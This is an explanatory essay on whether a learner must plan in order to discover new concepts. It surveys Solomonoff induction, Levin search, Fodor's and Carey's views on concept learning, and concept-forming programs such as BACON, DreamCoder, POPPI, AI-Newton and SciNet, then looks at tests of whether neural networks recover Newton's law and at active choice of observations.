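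The learner has two shortcomings as a discoverer. First, its forecast blends infinitely many programs, and that blend is not a reusable concept. Someone would have to pick out the program with the most weight and look inside it for useful parts. Second, no machine can calculate $M$ exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print its next bit.

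### The cost of trying everything

A 100-bit program takes up about as much space as twelve characters of ordinary text. But there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, strings of that length, and nearly as many shorter ones. A computer testing a billion strings a second would need 40 trillion years to test the 100-bit strings alone.

A learner of this kind would run out of computing time long before it ran out of data. An observation that rules out half the candidates provides one bit of information, so a hundred such observations could single out one program among $2^{100}$. The bound on the errors of Solomonoff induction grows only in proportion to the length of the program, whereas the number of candidates doubles with every added bit.

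In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that divides computing time among programs as well as possible when nobody knows which one will work. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, starts from the case of two programs. Someone who can't tell which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin search does the same with all programs at once and gives each a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the time, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits.

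*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase $i$, the search runs each program of length $\ell$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps and checks any answer that comes out. The shares add up to at most 1, so the whole phase takes at most $2^i$ steps. Suppose that one program of length $\ell$ can find an answer, and the search can check it, in $t$ steps altogether. The search will succeed no later than the first phase in which $2^{i-\ell}$ reaches $t$. With the earlier phases included, the total time $T$ satisfies

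$$T < 4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$$

On a machine that runs a billion steps a second, the search would find a 20-bit program that needs a thousand steps within about four seconds. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the limit is 160 quadrillion years. The search time also depends on how long the program runs, so a 20-bit program that runs for a million steps takes about as long to find as a 40-bit program that runs for one step.

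The factor $2^\ell$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so, as *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out, Levin search is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor. In practice, that constant makes it unusable. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) suggests that an improvement would have to avoid running every program, but then something has to decide which ones to skip. Planning could do this, and so could a better vocabulary, as in the example of the symbol for "prime". Such a vocabulary can come from library learning, in which a program adds reusable pieces to its own language.

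Levin search does not plan, and unlike Solomonoff's learner, it can run on a real machine. But it needs a way to check answers. Checking is easy for a proposed factor of a large number, but hard for a new concept whose uses may not exist yet. A designer could instead have it search for a short program that reproduces the existing data within a time limit, which a computer can check.

### Fodor's argument

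From 1975 onwards the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that testing hypotheses never gives anyone a new concept. His first premise is that people learn a concept by forming hypotheses and testing them against examples. If an experimenter shows people coloured shapes and calls some of them "daxes", one person might guess that daxes are the small ones, then that they are the red circles, and finally, correctly, that they are the things that are green or triangular.

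Fodor's next premise is that a person can test a hypothesis only if they can already think it, which requires having the concepts it contains. The correct hypothesis about daxes contains the concept the person was supposed to be learning, *green or triangular*. So they had the concept before the experiment was over. They learned only that the word "dax" goes with it, which Fodor called fixing a belief.

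*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes three versions of Fodor's argument. In 1975 Fodor mainly argued that learning cannot let a mind express more than it could before. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, where writing more code cannot extend what the language can express. In 1981 Fodor added that philosophers had failed to define most everyday concepts in simpler terms. He concluded that people do not build *carburetor* out of other concepts, so it must be innate, though he wrote, "I am not convinced myself." *Prime number* was one of the few exceptions, since mathematicians had designed it to have a definition. In 2008 he went further and said that people cannot learn even combinations such as *green or triangular*.

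In the number game, Bayes' rule moved weight between three rules and could not add a fourth, which supports Fodor's argument. But a planner has to describe its goals and steps using the concepts it already has, so the argument would limit a planner just as much. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that planners can discover things that other learners can't.

### Learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey accepts that most everyday concepts have no definition but denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. Her example in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling finds north by picking out the point around which the night sky turns. In a planetarium, researchers made the sky turn around a different point, and the birds later steered by that one. The bird has a mechanism that works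 out one answer, without comparing several candidates for north.

Carey thinks that people get many concepts almost as directly. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms the concept *same kind of animal as that one* without testing anything. Rule and Piantadosi are less sure that the bunting gains a new concept, since it may only be filling in a detail of one it was born with. If Carey is right, a learner can gain a concept without elimination or planning. But evolution has prepared learners for these concepts, and it can hardly have prepared them for *electromagnetic field*. Carey says that the harder concepts can take years to learn, often with study in which learners deliberately direct their own thinking.

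Carey's main example of a harder case is counting. Young children can recite "one, two, three" well before they know what the words mean. They then take about a year to learn the first three or four meanings, one at a time. At around three and a half, they suddenly understand all the words they can recite. Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The words in the memorised list serve as placeholders, and the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. Carey (2004) compares this with the history of mathematics, in which *number* at first covered only the positive whole numbers and later included zero, fractions and negative numbers.

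Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the explanation is circular. To consider the idea that each number word means one more than the last, a child must already be able to represent "one more" for any number. Otherwise the child might equally conclude that the words start again after ten, with "eleven" meaning one.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered with a working model. Its hypotheses are small programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. The researchers supplied the building blocks, which include tests for sets of one, two or three objects, a way to remove an object from a set, a way to find the next word in the counting list, and recursion, which lets a program use itself as a part. They did not supply the idea of "one more" as an operation on numbers. One of the infinitely many combinations of these parts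 is:

- If the set has one object, say "one".
- Otherwise, remove an object, find the word for the objects that remain, and say the next word on the list.

The model used Bayes' rule with a preference for short programs and a penalty for recursion. Its data were simulated pairs of words and sets, with each word appearing as often as it does in speech to young children. With few examples, the best program handled only "one" correctly. More examples favoured programs that also handled "two" and then "three". Eventually the counting program explained the data well enough to outweigh its complexity, and the model switched to it abruptly, much as children do. When the researchers gave the model number words that started again after five, it learned that system instead.

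The model did not choose its data or work towards the idea of counting. It changed small pieces of its programs at random, kept changes according to how probable they made the resulting program, and ran for a million steps. So elimination combined with random search can reach a rule that nobody had listed. But the designers helped it considerably. For the system that restarts after five, they had to steer the search towards certain kinds of recursive program. They also set a penalty for recursion, without which the model learned to count too early, soon after learning "one".

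Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, argue that the 2012 model does not answer Fodor, because it starts with all the parts that counting requires. Their own model searches for analogies between what it has already learned and the symbols around it. Once it has learned "one", "two" and "three", it can detect that two steps along the list match two additions of an object. It then constructs a new kind of number based on the words themselves. This could explain why extra practice at counting small sets helps children who already know the first three words. Under the 2012 model, that practice should make no difference, because these children already understand those sets.

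In its current form, however, Das and colleagues' program picks from 75 systems of number meanings that the researchers specified, so it does not produce an idea from outside that list either. Das and colleagues also suppose that people have a general mental grammar that they could use to build new kinds of number, though they find it hard to use. Fodor could reply that such a grammar could already express the concept.

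### What a language can express and what anyone has considered

This reply uses "having a concept" in a very weak sense. The philosopher Georges Rey calls a concept "possessed" if it could one day become available for thought, and "manifest" if it is available now. He argues that bootstrapping only makes possessed concepts manifest. Carey answers that this kind of possession is "unproblematic, but empty". Everyone would agree that a newborn possesses *quark* in this sense, because some newborns grow up to be physicists.

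Rule and Piantadosi argue that people cannot gain expressive power, even in principle, because the human mind, like an ordinary programming language, can already describe every possible computation given enough time and memory. If concepts are computations, each one can be described in simpler parts, even if it has no dictionary definition. A learner can still gain easier access to particular concepts.

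Their example is a word processor. With nothing but a keyboard, it can display the text of *The Hobbit*, but a typist has to supply the whole book, about 587,000 bits of information. A second program has nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user then has to supply only the order of the chapters, about 57 bits. Both programs can display exactly the same texts, but it would be odd to say that both contain *The Hobbit* to the same degree. Rule and Piantadosi therefore measure how far a learner has a concept $c$ by the difference

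$$T(c) - R(c)$$

where $T(c)$ is the information needed to specify the concept and $R(c)$ is the part that the learner still has to get from elsewhere. On this measure, even Fodor's fixing of beliefs is a kind of concept learning. Evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable also reduces the information needed to pick it out.

Limits on memory make the difference clearer. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot directly form a concept that takes six. But it can build two groups of three symbols, name each group, and then combine the two names. Fodor accepted that such limits could matter in practice but set them aside as uninteresting. Yet they are what matters for discovery, as the example of *prime number* showed.

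Rule and Piantadosi credit Deigan with a related reply about learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner might be able to produce a certain hypothesis but take a very long time to do so, and even longer to produce it again. It can't reliably think of the hypothesis until it has found and labeled it.

A hypothesis can therefore be missing because the learner's language cannot express it, or because the language can express it but nobody has considered it. Elimination will never produce the first kind, but a program that generates candidates and eliminates the bad ones can find the second, given enough time. Nearly all the concepts scientists have discovered were probably of the second kind. The exceptions may be concepts that depended on a new instrument, as *temperature* depended on the thermometer. But the thermometer provided new data, and a passive learner could have used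 its readings if someone else had built it.

### When the truth is not on the list

Real learners have limited time, so they consider only a small part of the hypotheses they could express. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists are normally in this position. They often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is reliable only if the truth was among the theories they considered. Stanford's history suggests that it often was not, and that scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about equally well. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised the same worry earlier, asking "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*).

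Stanford's critics reply that parts of an old theory often survive in the new one, so scientists may be right to trust those parts. This reply concerns how far to believe current theories, and it doesn't help anyone find a theory that no one has thought of yet. A physicist comparing theories of radiation in 1899 could not have given any weight to the quantum, because no one had proposed it.

A learner can add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", in case all its rules are wrong. In the number game, the program might give this 10% and each of its three rules 30%. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of each number if none of the rules were true, and nobody can calculate that for a rule that nobody has described. Suppose the program treats all 30 numbers as equally likely in that case. Each odd number then doubles the odds in favour of "odd numbers" over the catch-all. After ten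 draws, those odds are over 3,000 to 1, even though "odd numbers" is still wrong.

A fixed test for missing numbers would work better. If the rule were "odd numbers", thirty draws should turn up about 13 of the 15 odd numbers, but the program will never draw more than seven. The test could detect that something was wrong without any planning, though it would not identify the true rule.

Economists and philosophers have studied how a learner should respond when a new possibility comes to mind, which they call awareness growth. The best-known proposal, from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), is that a person who becomes aware of something new should keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If "odd numbers" stood at 60% and "odd primes" at 40%, and a new rule gets 10%, the old rules drop to 54% and 36%, still a ratio of three to two. The proposal does not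 specify how much probability the new possibility should get. An earlier working paper by Karni and Vierø distinguishes discovering new actions and outcomes, which enlarges the set of possibilities, from discovering new links between familiar actions and outcomes. Discovering a link can raise an event's probability from zero, which Bayes' rule alone cannot do.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, question whether a belief-revision rule designed for learning facts also suits new ideas. A new idea can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose it occurs to someone for the first time that the person who chose the hidden rule might be a mathematician. That thought could reasonably make "odd primes" more likely than before, even though it doesn't compete with "odd numbers" or "odd primes".

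Elimination can quickly test an idea once it has been suggested. If someone suggests "one less than a multiple of 4" when the program has settled on "odd numbers", the program gives the new rule 10% of the weight and leaves 90% for the old one. Each further draw favours the new rule by 15 to 7, and after ten draws it has more than 99% of the weight. But neither Bayes' rule nor reverse Bayesianism would have produced the suggestion, which could have come from a person, a planner or a random search.

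People can prepare for possibilities they have not yet thought of. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that new possibilities always take people by surprise, but people learn to recognise situations where surprises are likely. A researcher who recognises such a situation can set aside time to look for new hypotheses, which is a modest kind of planning. In the number game, a fixed instruction to start generating new rules whenever too many odd numbers fail to appear would serve the same purpose.

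## What new concepts have programs formed from data they were given?

Some programs add terms to their own vocabulary while looking for patterns in data they were given. Most do this by compression, which means finding a shorter way to describe the data or the solutions to a set of problems. A term that shortens many descriptions may be a useful concept. People already knew nearly all the concepts formed this way, so it matters how much the programs' designers contributed.

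### BACON

Pat Langley developed the program BACON from the late 1970s, with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It looks for laws in tables of numbers, using a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON defines a new quantity, their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it defines their product. If a quantity is the same in every row, BACON reports a law.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, $D$, to the time it takes to orbit, $P$. The table below gives $D$ as a multiple of Earth's distance and $P$ in Earth years.

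| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so BACON computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This product rises as $D/P$ falls, so BACON multiplies these two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet.

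Later versions of BACON could also give an object a property that wasn't in the table. If different wires carried different currents from the same battery, BACON assigned each wire a number that accounted for the difference. Physicists call this number the wire's conductance.

BACON did not need a plan, because each step depended only on how the columns already in its table rose and fell. But its designers had chosen which quantities to put in the table, whereas Kepler had to find out for himself that distance and period were the quantities to compare. The designers had also chosen rules that suit laws made of ratios, products and powers.

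### Library learning in DreamCoder

BACON built its new quantities to find a law in one table. Library learning can save much more work, because the program keeps the terms it invents and can reuse them in later problems. The best-known example is DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It receives sets of small problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, each with a few examples of correct answers, and has to write a program for each problem that produces those answers.

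DreamCoder repeats three phases. In the wake phase, it takes a random batch of problems and searches for programs that solve them. A neural network, a mathematical function adjusted by training, estimates which programs are most likely to work, and DreamCoder tries those first. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that several solutions share and adds the most useful pieces to its library as new commands. In the dreaming phase, it assembles random programs from the library to create unlimited practice problems. It trains the network on these and on the real problems it has already solved.

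DreamCoder adds a command only if doing so reduces the total description length. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same method to descriptions of events, writes this total as

$$L(\text{Library}) + \sum_i L(\text{Program}_i \mid \text{Library})$$

The first term is the cost of defining the commands, and the second is the length of all the solutions written with them.

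Suppose a language has 16 commands, so that specifying one takes 4 bits, and DreamCoder has used it to solve three problems: doubling every number in a list, squaring every number, and subtracting one from every number. Each solution takes 14 commands, so the three take 168 bits in total. Twelve of the commands are the same in every solution and mean "go through the list, do the following to each item and collect the results". The other two specify what to do to each item.

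DreamCoder can now turn the twelve shared commands into one new command, which programmers call *map*. Defining *map* takes 48 bits. Each solution shrinks to three commands, and specifying one of 17 commands takes about 4.1 bits, so the three solutions together take 37 bits. The total falls from 168 bits to 85. If DreamCoder had solved only one of these problems, adding *map* would have raised the total from 56 bits to 60, and DreamCoder would have left it out.

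Like the symbol for "prime", the new command makes similar problems much easier to solve. There are about 72 million billion sequences of 14 commands from the old language, and a computer testing a billion a second would need more than two years to try them all. There are only 4,913 sequences of three commands from the new language, which would take about five millionths of a second. But each extra command slows down searches that don't need it. Trying every sequence of ten commands takes nearly twice as long with 17 commands as with 16. Ellis and colleagues explain that the library makes solutions shorter but adds options at each step, and that the neural network compensates by directing the search away from unlikely options.

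DreamCoder discovered *map* from two programs, one that doubled each item in a list and one that subtracted one from each item. At first, the programs shared no visible piece corresponding to *map*, so DreamCoder had to rewrite them in equivalent ways until one appeared. There were about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings, but Ellis and colleagues found a compact way to represent them all, which reduced the computation from centuries to minutes.

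New commands can build on earlier ones. DreamCoder built a library of about 20 commands from 109 problems about lists. It first learned a command that keeps only the items that pass a test, then used it to build one that finds the largest number in a list. It used that command to build another that finds the second largest, the third largest and so on, which let it sort a list in five commands. DreamCoder found this short program in less than ten minutes. The same program takes 32 commands in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for that version would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

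This is strong evidence that a better vocabulary can make an otherwise impossible search easy without planning. When DreamCoder worked on finding the largest number, it was not doing so to help it sort later. It is a borderline case because its neural network learns from past problems which commands are likely to help. But the network only ranks candidate programs, and DreamCoder sets itself no intermediate goals. It depended on the researchers to supply problems in which the easier ones led to the harder ones. Ellis and colleagues point out that people choose and invent their own problems, sometimes as stepping stones, and describe building systems that do this as an important next step.

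In another test, DreamCoder received numerical examples of 60 laws and identities from physics revision sheets. It started with arithmetic and general commands for handling lists, including *map*. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws. It had also built commands for adding vectors and measuring their length, and a pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance. It used that pattern for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The pattern satisfies the definition of a concept because it sorts laws into a kind and shortens more than one of them. But people had already grouped the right quantities for each law, as they had for BACON.

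When Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a few basic commands from a 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, it reinvented *map* and many other standard tools. It worked on 20 introductory programming problems for five days on 64 processors, or about a year of computing time in total. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning this much from so few starting commands is unlikely to be the best route to AI.

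Versions of the system without the library or the neural network solved fewer new problems, as did versions that stored whole solutions instead of shared pieces. On drawing and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all of the new problems, while no other version solved more than 60%.

Later work on language models supports the same point. In LEGO-Prover, language models prove theorems and store lemmas for later use. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that LEGO-Prover's designers claimed it constantly added reusable skills to its library. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) checked how often successful proofs used the stored lemmas and concluded that the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. A lemma that is useful only once is like the version of *map* that raised the total from 56 bits to 60.

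Other successors have improved the search for shared code, and *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) compares several of them. One, Stitch, guarantees that the pieces it finds are the best by its own measure, but it cannot use algebra to recognise that $x + x$ and $2x$ are the same. Other tools can, so they find shared structure in programs that look different.

All these methods judge a new command by problems that the system has already solved, so a command that would help only with future problems gets no credit. DreamCoder can do without foresight when future problems resemble past ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people and language models build libraries one problem at a time, without knowing what will come next. Scientists are usually in this position, where foresight would be most useful.

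### Inventing predicates

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which a program looks for logical rules that fit a set of examples. These rules use predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is the mother of". In predicate invention, the program adds a predicate that appears in neither the examples nor the background facts.

The standard example is *grandparent*. Suppose a program knows only who is whose mother or father. It then needs four rules to define *grandparent*, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, show that three rules are enough if the program can invent a relation, which they call *inv*:

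- A is a grandparent of B if A is *inv* of someone who is *inv* of B.
- A is *inv* of B if A is the mother of B.
- A is *inv* of B if A is the father of B.

People would call this relation *parent*. Using it shortens the definition from 12 mentions of relations to 7, and shortens the definition of *great-grandparent* from 32 to 8.

Cropper and Morel's system builds on an earlier one, Popper, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting conjectures. Popper generates a set of rules and tests it on the examples, and a single failure can rule out many other candidates. For example, it might propose that A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of B's mother. This rule misses grandfathers, and adding conditions can't fix that, so Popper excludes every stricter version. If it proposes that A is a grandparent of B whenever A is anyone's mother, the rule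 includes too many pairs, so Popper excludes every looser version.

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) acknowledged that the original Popper could not invent predicates. The 2021 version, called POPPI, can put a few unnamed relations into its rules. These start with no meaning and get it from the rules that define them in whichever candidate program passes the tests. A program that learns by elimination can therefore end up with a relation that nobody gave it. Neither the generator that supplies the candidates nor the tests involve planning.

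Cropper and Morel tested this on a simulated robot that can move one square to the right. The task was to learn a program that moves it 16 squares. Without invention, the program is a single rule that mentions relations 17 times. POPPI could define a new relation, "move four squares", and use it four times, which reduces the mentions to ten. Cropper and Morel limited each rule to five conditions, so the task could not be solved without invention. Rule and Piantadosi's mind that can combine only five symbols at once overcomes its limit in the same way.

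Inventing concepts slows a system down when the task doesn't need them. On a puzzle about finding duplicates in a list, POPPI took 91 seconds and Popper 48, because POPPI had more candidates to consider. POPPI also wasted effort on candidates logically equivalent to ones it had already ruled out. Its users still had to provide the examples, the relations it could start from and limits on the size of the rules. An older system in *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) needed even more help, because its users also had to supply definitions such as *map*, which DreamCoder found without being given it.

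Some problems require a program to find a numerical threshold as well as a new relation. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) describes tasks in which a member of a network becomes active if someone two links away has a high enough score. Without predicate invention, the system failed on all but the simplest task. With predicate invention alone, it found the two-link relation but needed a separate numerical method to work out how high the score had to be.

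An invented relation called *inv* is also hard for people to use. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that without a meaningful name, it is hard to tell what a predicate is for or whether it could be reused. Language models can suggest names and propose the predicates themselves. In *ADVENT* (2026), a language model uses examples to propose new predicates, such as whether a toy train has a red car. A logic program then checks whether each definition runs and how it behaves on the examples. This makes invention easier, but language models learn from human writing, so many of their proposals will be concepts that people already have.

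*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes using language models for predicate invention as a research programme, not yet a solved problem. It also points out that a logical check can show that a new predicate is consistent with the stated assumptions, but not that it matches a real regularity in nature. To show that, somebody has to compare the predicate with new observations.

### AI-Newton

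Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) combined these ideas in *AI-Newton*, a system that builds up a vocabulary for mechanics. They gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including collisions and planetary motion, and added random errors to the data. AI-Newton started with positions, times and the lengths of springs. It could do algebra and calculate rates of change, and it saved the concepts and laws it found so that it could use them in other experiments.

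AI-Newton defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. For mass, it hung each ball from the same spring and recorded how far the spring stretched. BACON had similarly given each wire its own number. In some runs, AI-Newton instead measured mass by the rate at which a ball bounced on a spring. The stretch depends on how strongly gravity pulls the ball, while the bouncing rate depends on how hard the ball is to accelerate. AI-Newton detected that the two definitions gave equivalent numbers and kept only one.

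AI-Newton also extended laws that had failed. It found that when balls collide elastically, their total kinetic energy, or energy of motion, is the same before and after. This law fails when a ball is attached to a spring. AI-Newton searched for a simple term that would restore the law and found the energy stored in the spring. It added terms for gravity in the same way and arrived at the conservation of energy. Maxwell's displacement current also began as an extra term in an existing law, although he got it from his mechanical model.

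On average, AI-Newton defined about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law. Its designers did not give it the concepts of *mass* or *energy*, but they did give it templates for the kinds of concept to look for. One template was for a fixed property of an object that a particular experiment can measure, and *mass* fits this exactly. The designers also chose experiments simple enough to reveal one concept at a time.

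AI-Newton is less passive than DreamCoder, because it chooses which experiment to analyse next. A formula favours experiments that have recently led to discoveries and experiments it has seldom tried:

$$V = R + \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+N}}$$

Here $R$ is the recent reward from an experiment and $N$ is the number of times AI-Newton has already selected it. This selection rule is a simple form of curiosity, but the system cannot design experiments that are not on the list. When Fang and colleagues removed some experiments at random, it still found the important laws, though the time it needed varied.

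### SciNet

BACON, DreamCoder, POPPI and AI-Newton all write their concepts in symbols. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) looked for concepts inside a neural network. Their system, SciNet, has an encoder that turns observations into a few numbers and a decoder that has to answer a question about the physical system from those numbers alone. Training rewards correct answers, so the encoder has to put whatever the decoder needs into those numbers.

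In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a swinging pendulum that was gradually slowing down, and had to predict its position at other times. The bottleneck could hold three numbers. After training, one number tracked how strongly friction slowed the pendulum, another tracked the strength of the force pulling it back, and the third hardly varied. SciNet stored the two properties separately and left the third number unused because part of its training favors keeping the numbers independent.

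In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Mars sometimes appears from Earth to stop and move backwards, but as seen from the Sun, both planets move steadily, Earth by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. Iten and colleagues let SciNet store only two numbers and update them each week only by adding a constant. SciNet learned from 3,665 simulated weekly observations to store two combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Its predictions were off by less than 0.4% of a full circle.

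SciNet therefore switched to Copernicus's Sun-centred view, although all its data came from Earth. But its designers made that switch much easier by simulating circular orbits, on which the Sun-centred angles change at a steady rate, and requiring the stored numbers to change at a steady rate too. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may have no description that simple, and suggest trying increasingly complex update rules. A program could do that without planning, but it would no longer have a designer's hint about which rule to use. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) removed that hint for the same simulated solar system. Its network learned both the hidden quantities and the equations for how they change, and, like SciNet, it stored combinations of the Sun-centred angles.

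The researchers also had to recognise what SciNet had found, which they did by comparing its two numbers with the Sun-centred angles they already knew about. They expect that in more complicated cases it will be hard to extract an idea people can understand. They could still learn something without knowing what to look for. When SciNet had to predict measurements on a simple quantum system, its errors stopped falling substantially once the bottleneck had room for two numbers, the number quantum theory requires. With two such systems together, it needed six.

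### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

SciNet's small bottleneck forced it to summarise. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a large network without such a bottleneck would find the physics behind planetary motion. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a measure where 1 means a perfect fit.

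Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had organised orbits by the planets' masses, positions and velocities. If it had, it should have quickly learned to predict other quantities that depend on them. They made 100 small datasets of such quantities and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

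The next test was about gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict this force. Because a planet's mass is difficult to infer from its orbit, they included two force readings from every solar system in the test. The network only had to learn how the force changed with distance. They used another program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. In five samples, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they gave a much simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

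Vafa and colleagues again got a meaningless formula when they trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. They also tried three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a smaller version of the task. The models' predictions were mostly poor, although the researchers had not told them that the numbers were forces.

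Neural networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello nearly always predict a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the networks had kept enough information about the board to predict a legal next move, and that their original training did not reward keeping more.

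Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of Vafa's network was partly to blame. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, it represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, its internal map of space was distorted, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

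This improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. A network with access to 100 past positions had learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, as Kepler might have done. The ellipse's properties could be read from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (a score of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9).

Liu and colleagues then let the network use only the last two positions. If $\vec r_t$ is the current position and $\Delta t$ is the short time between observations, Newton's laws imply

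$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms on the right give where the planet would be if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the pull of gravity, where $\vec a_t$ is the planet's acceleration. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it must estimate this pull. The score for force rose to about 0.999, and the score for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

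This reply shows that a transformer can form something like the concept of force, but it does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, every planet orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also searched inside the network for a quantity they already knew, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not produce Newton's equations, and that their method works only if researchers know what to look for.

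### When compression yields a concept

The network with the longer memory, which had learned ellipses, predicted orbits better than the one that had learned about force, so a researcher who cared only about prediction would have chosen the longer memory. Liu and colleagues limited the other network to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two. This restriction supplied part of the discovery, much as the steady update rule did for SciNet.

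An ellipse is also a concept, and a good one for predicting orbits alone. Newton's law is a better summary when the data also include things ellipses can't describe, such as falling apples, tides and planets that pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues simulated only orbits and left out the pull between planets. AI-Newton's experiments were far more varied, and *mass* and *energy* each helped explain many of them.

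Even varied data may not be enough if the learner has room for a separate explanation of every case. DreamCoder penalises the total length of its library, so ten special rules are penalised more than one general rule. A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers, like the one Vafa and colleagues used, has room for many special rules, and ordinary training does not directly penalise them. That would explain why its implied law of gravity changed from one sample to the next. Compression is therefore most likely to produce a concept when the same piece can help with many different problems and the learner is penalised for every extra piece.

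The learner must also be able to reuse the piece. DreamCoder can use *map* in any later program, and POPPI can use an invented relation several times within a set of rules. In SciNet, only the decoder trained alongside the two numbers can use them until a person works out what they mean.

Several of these programs formed reusable concepts, although none introduced a term because it predicted a later use for it. The computation was also manageable, with DreamCoder typically needing about a day on 20 to 100 processors. This counts against the claim that only planning can keep the computation for discovery manageable, but people had chosen the problems, the starting vocabulary and the restrictions, often with the answer in mind. Nobody can choose these with the answer in mind when the concept is one that no one has yet. A network trained only on orbits may need data on other kinds of motion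 before force becomes worth representing, and none of these programs could collect such data.

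## Does a learner have to choose what it observes?

A network trained on ten million solar systems could be trained on ten million more and still have no data on falling apples. Someone would have to supply that data, or the network would have to collect it. A learner that chooses its own observations can learn from far fewer of them, and some questions can be answered only by experiment. But a learner can choose observations using a fixed formula, so even if it has to choose, it may not have to plan.

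### Finding a threshold

Suppose a dye turns red above a certain concentration of acid, and a chemist wants to find that threshold to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the samples arrive at random concentrations, most are too far from the threshold to help locate it. A thousand random samples lie about 0.001 apart on average, so the chemist needs on the order of 1,000.

A chemist who can choose what to test starts at 0.5 and then tries 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the colour. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests it is 1/1,024 wide. Making the answer another thousand times more precise takes ten more chosen tests, or about a million random samples.

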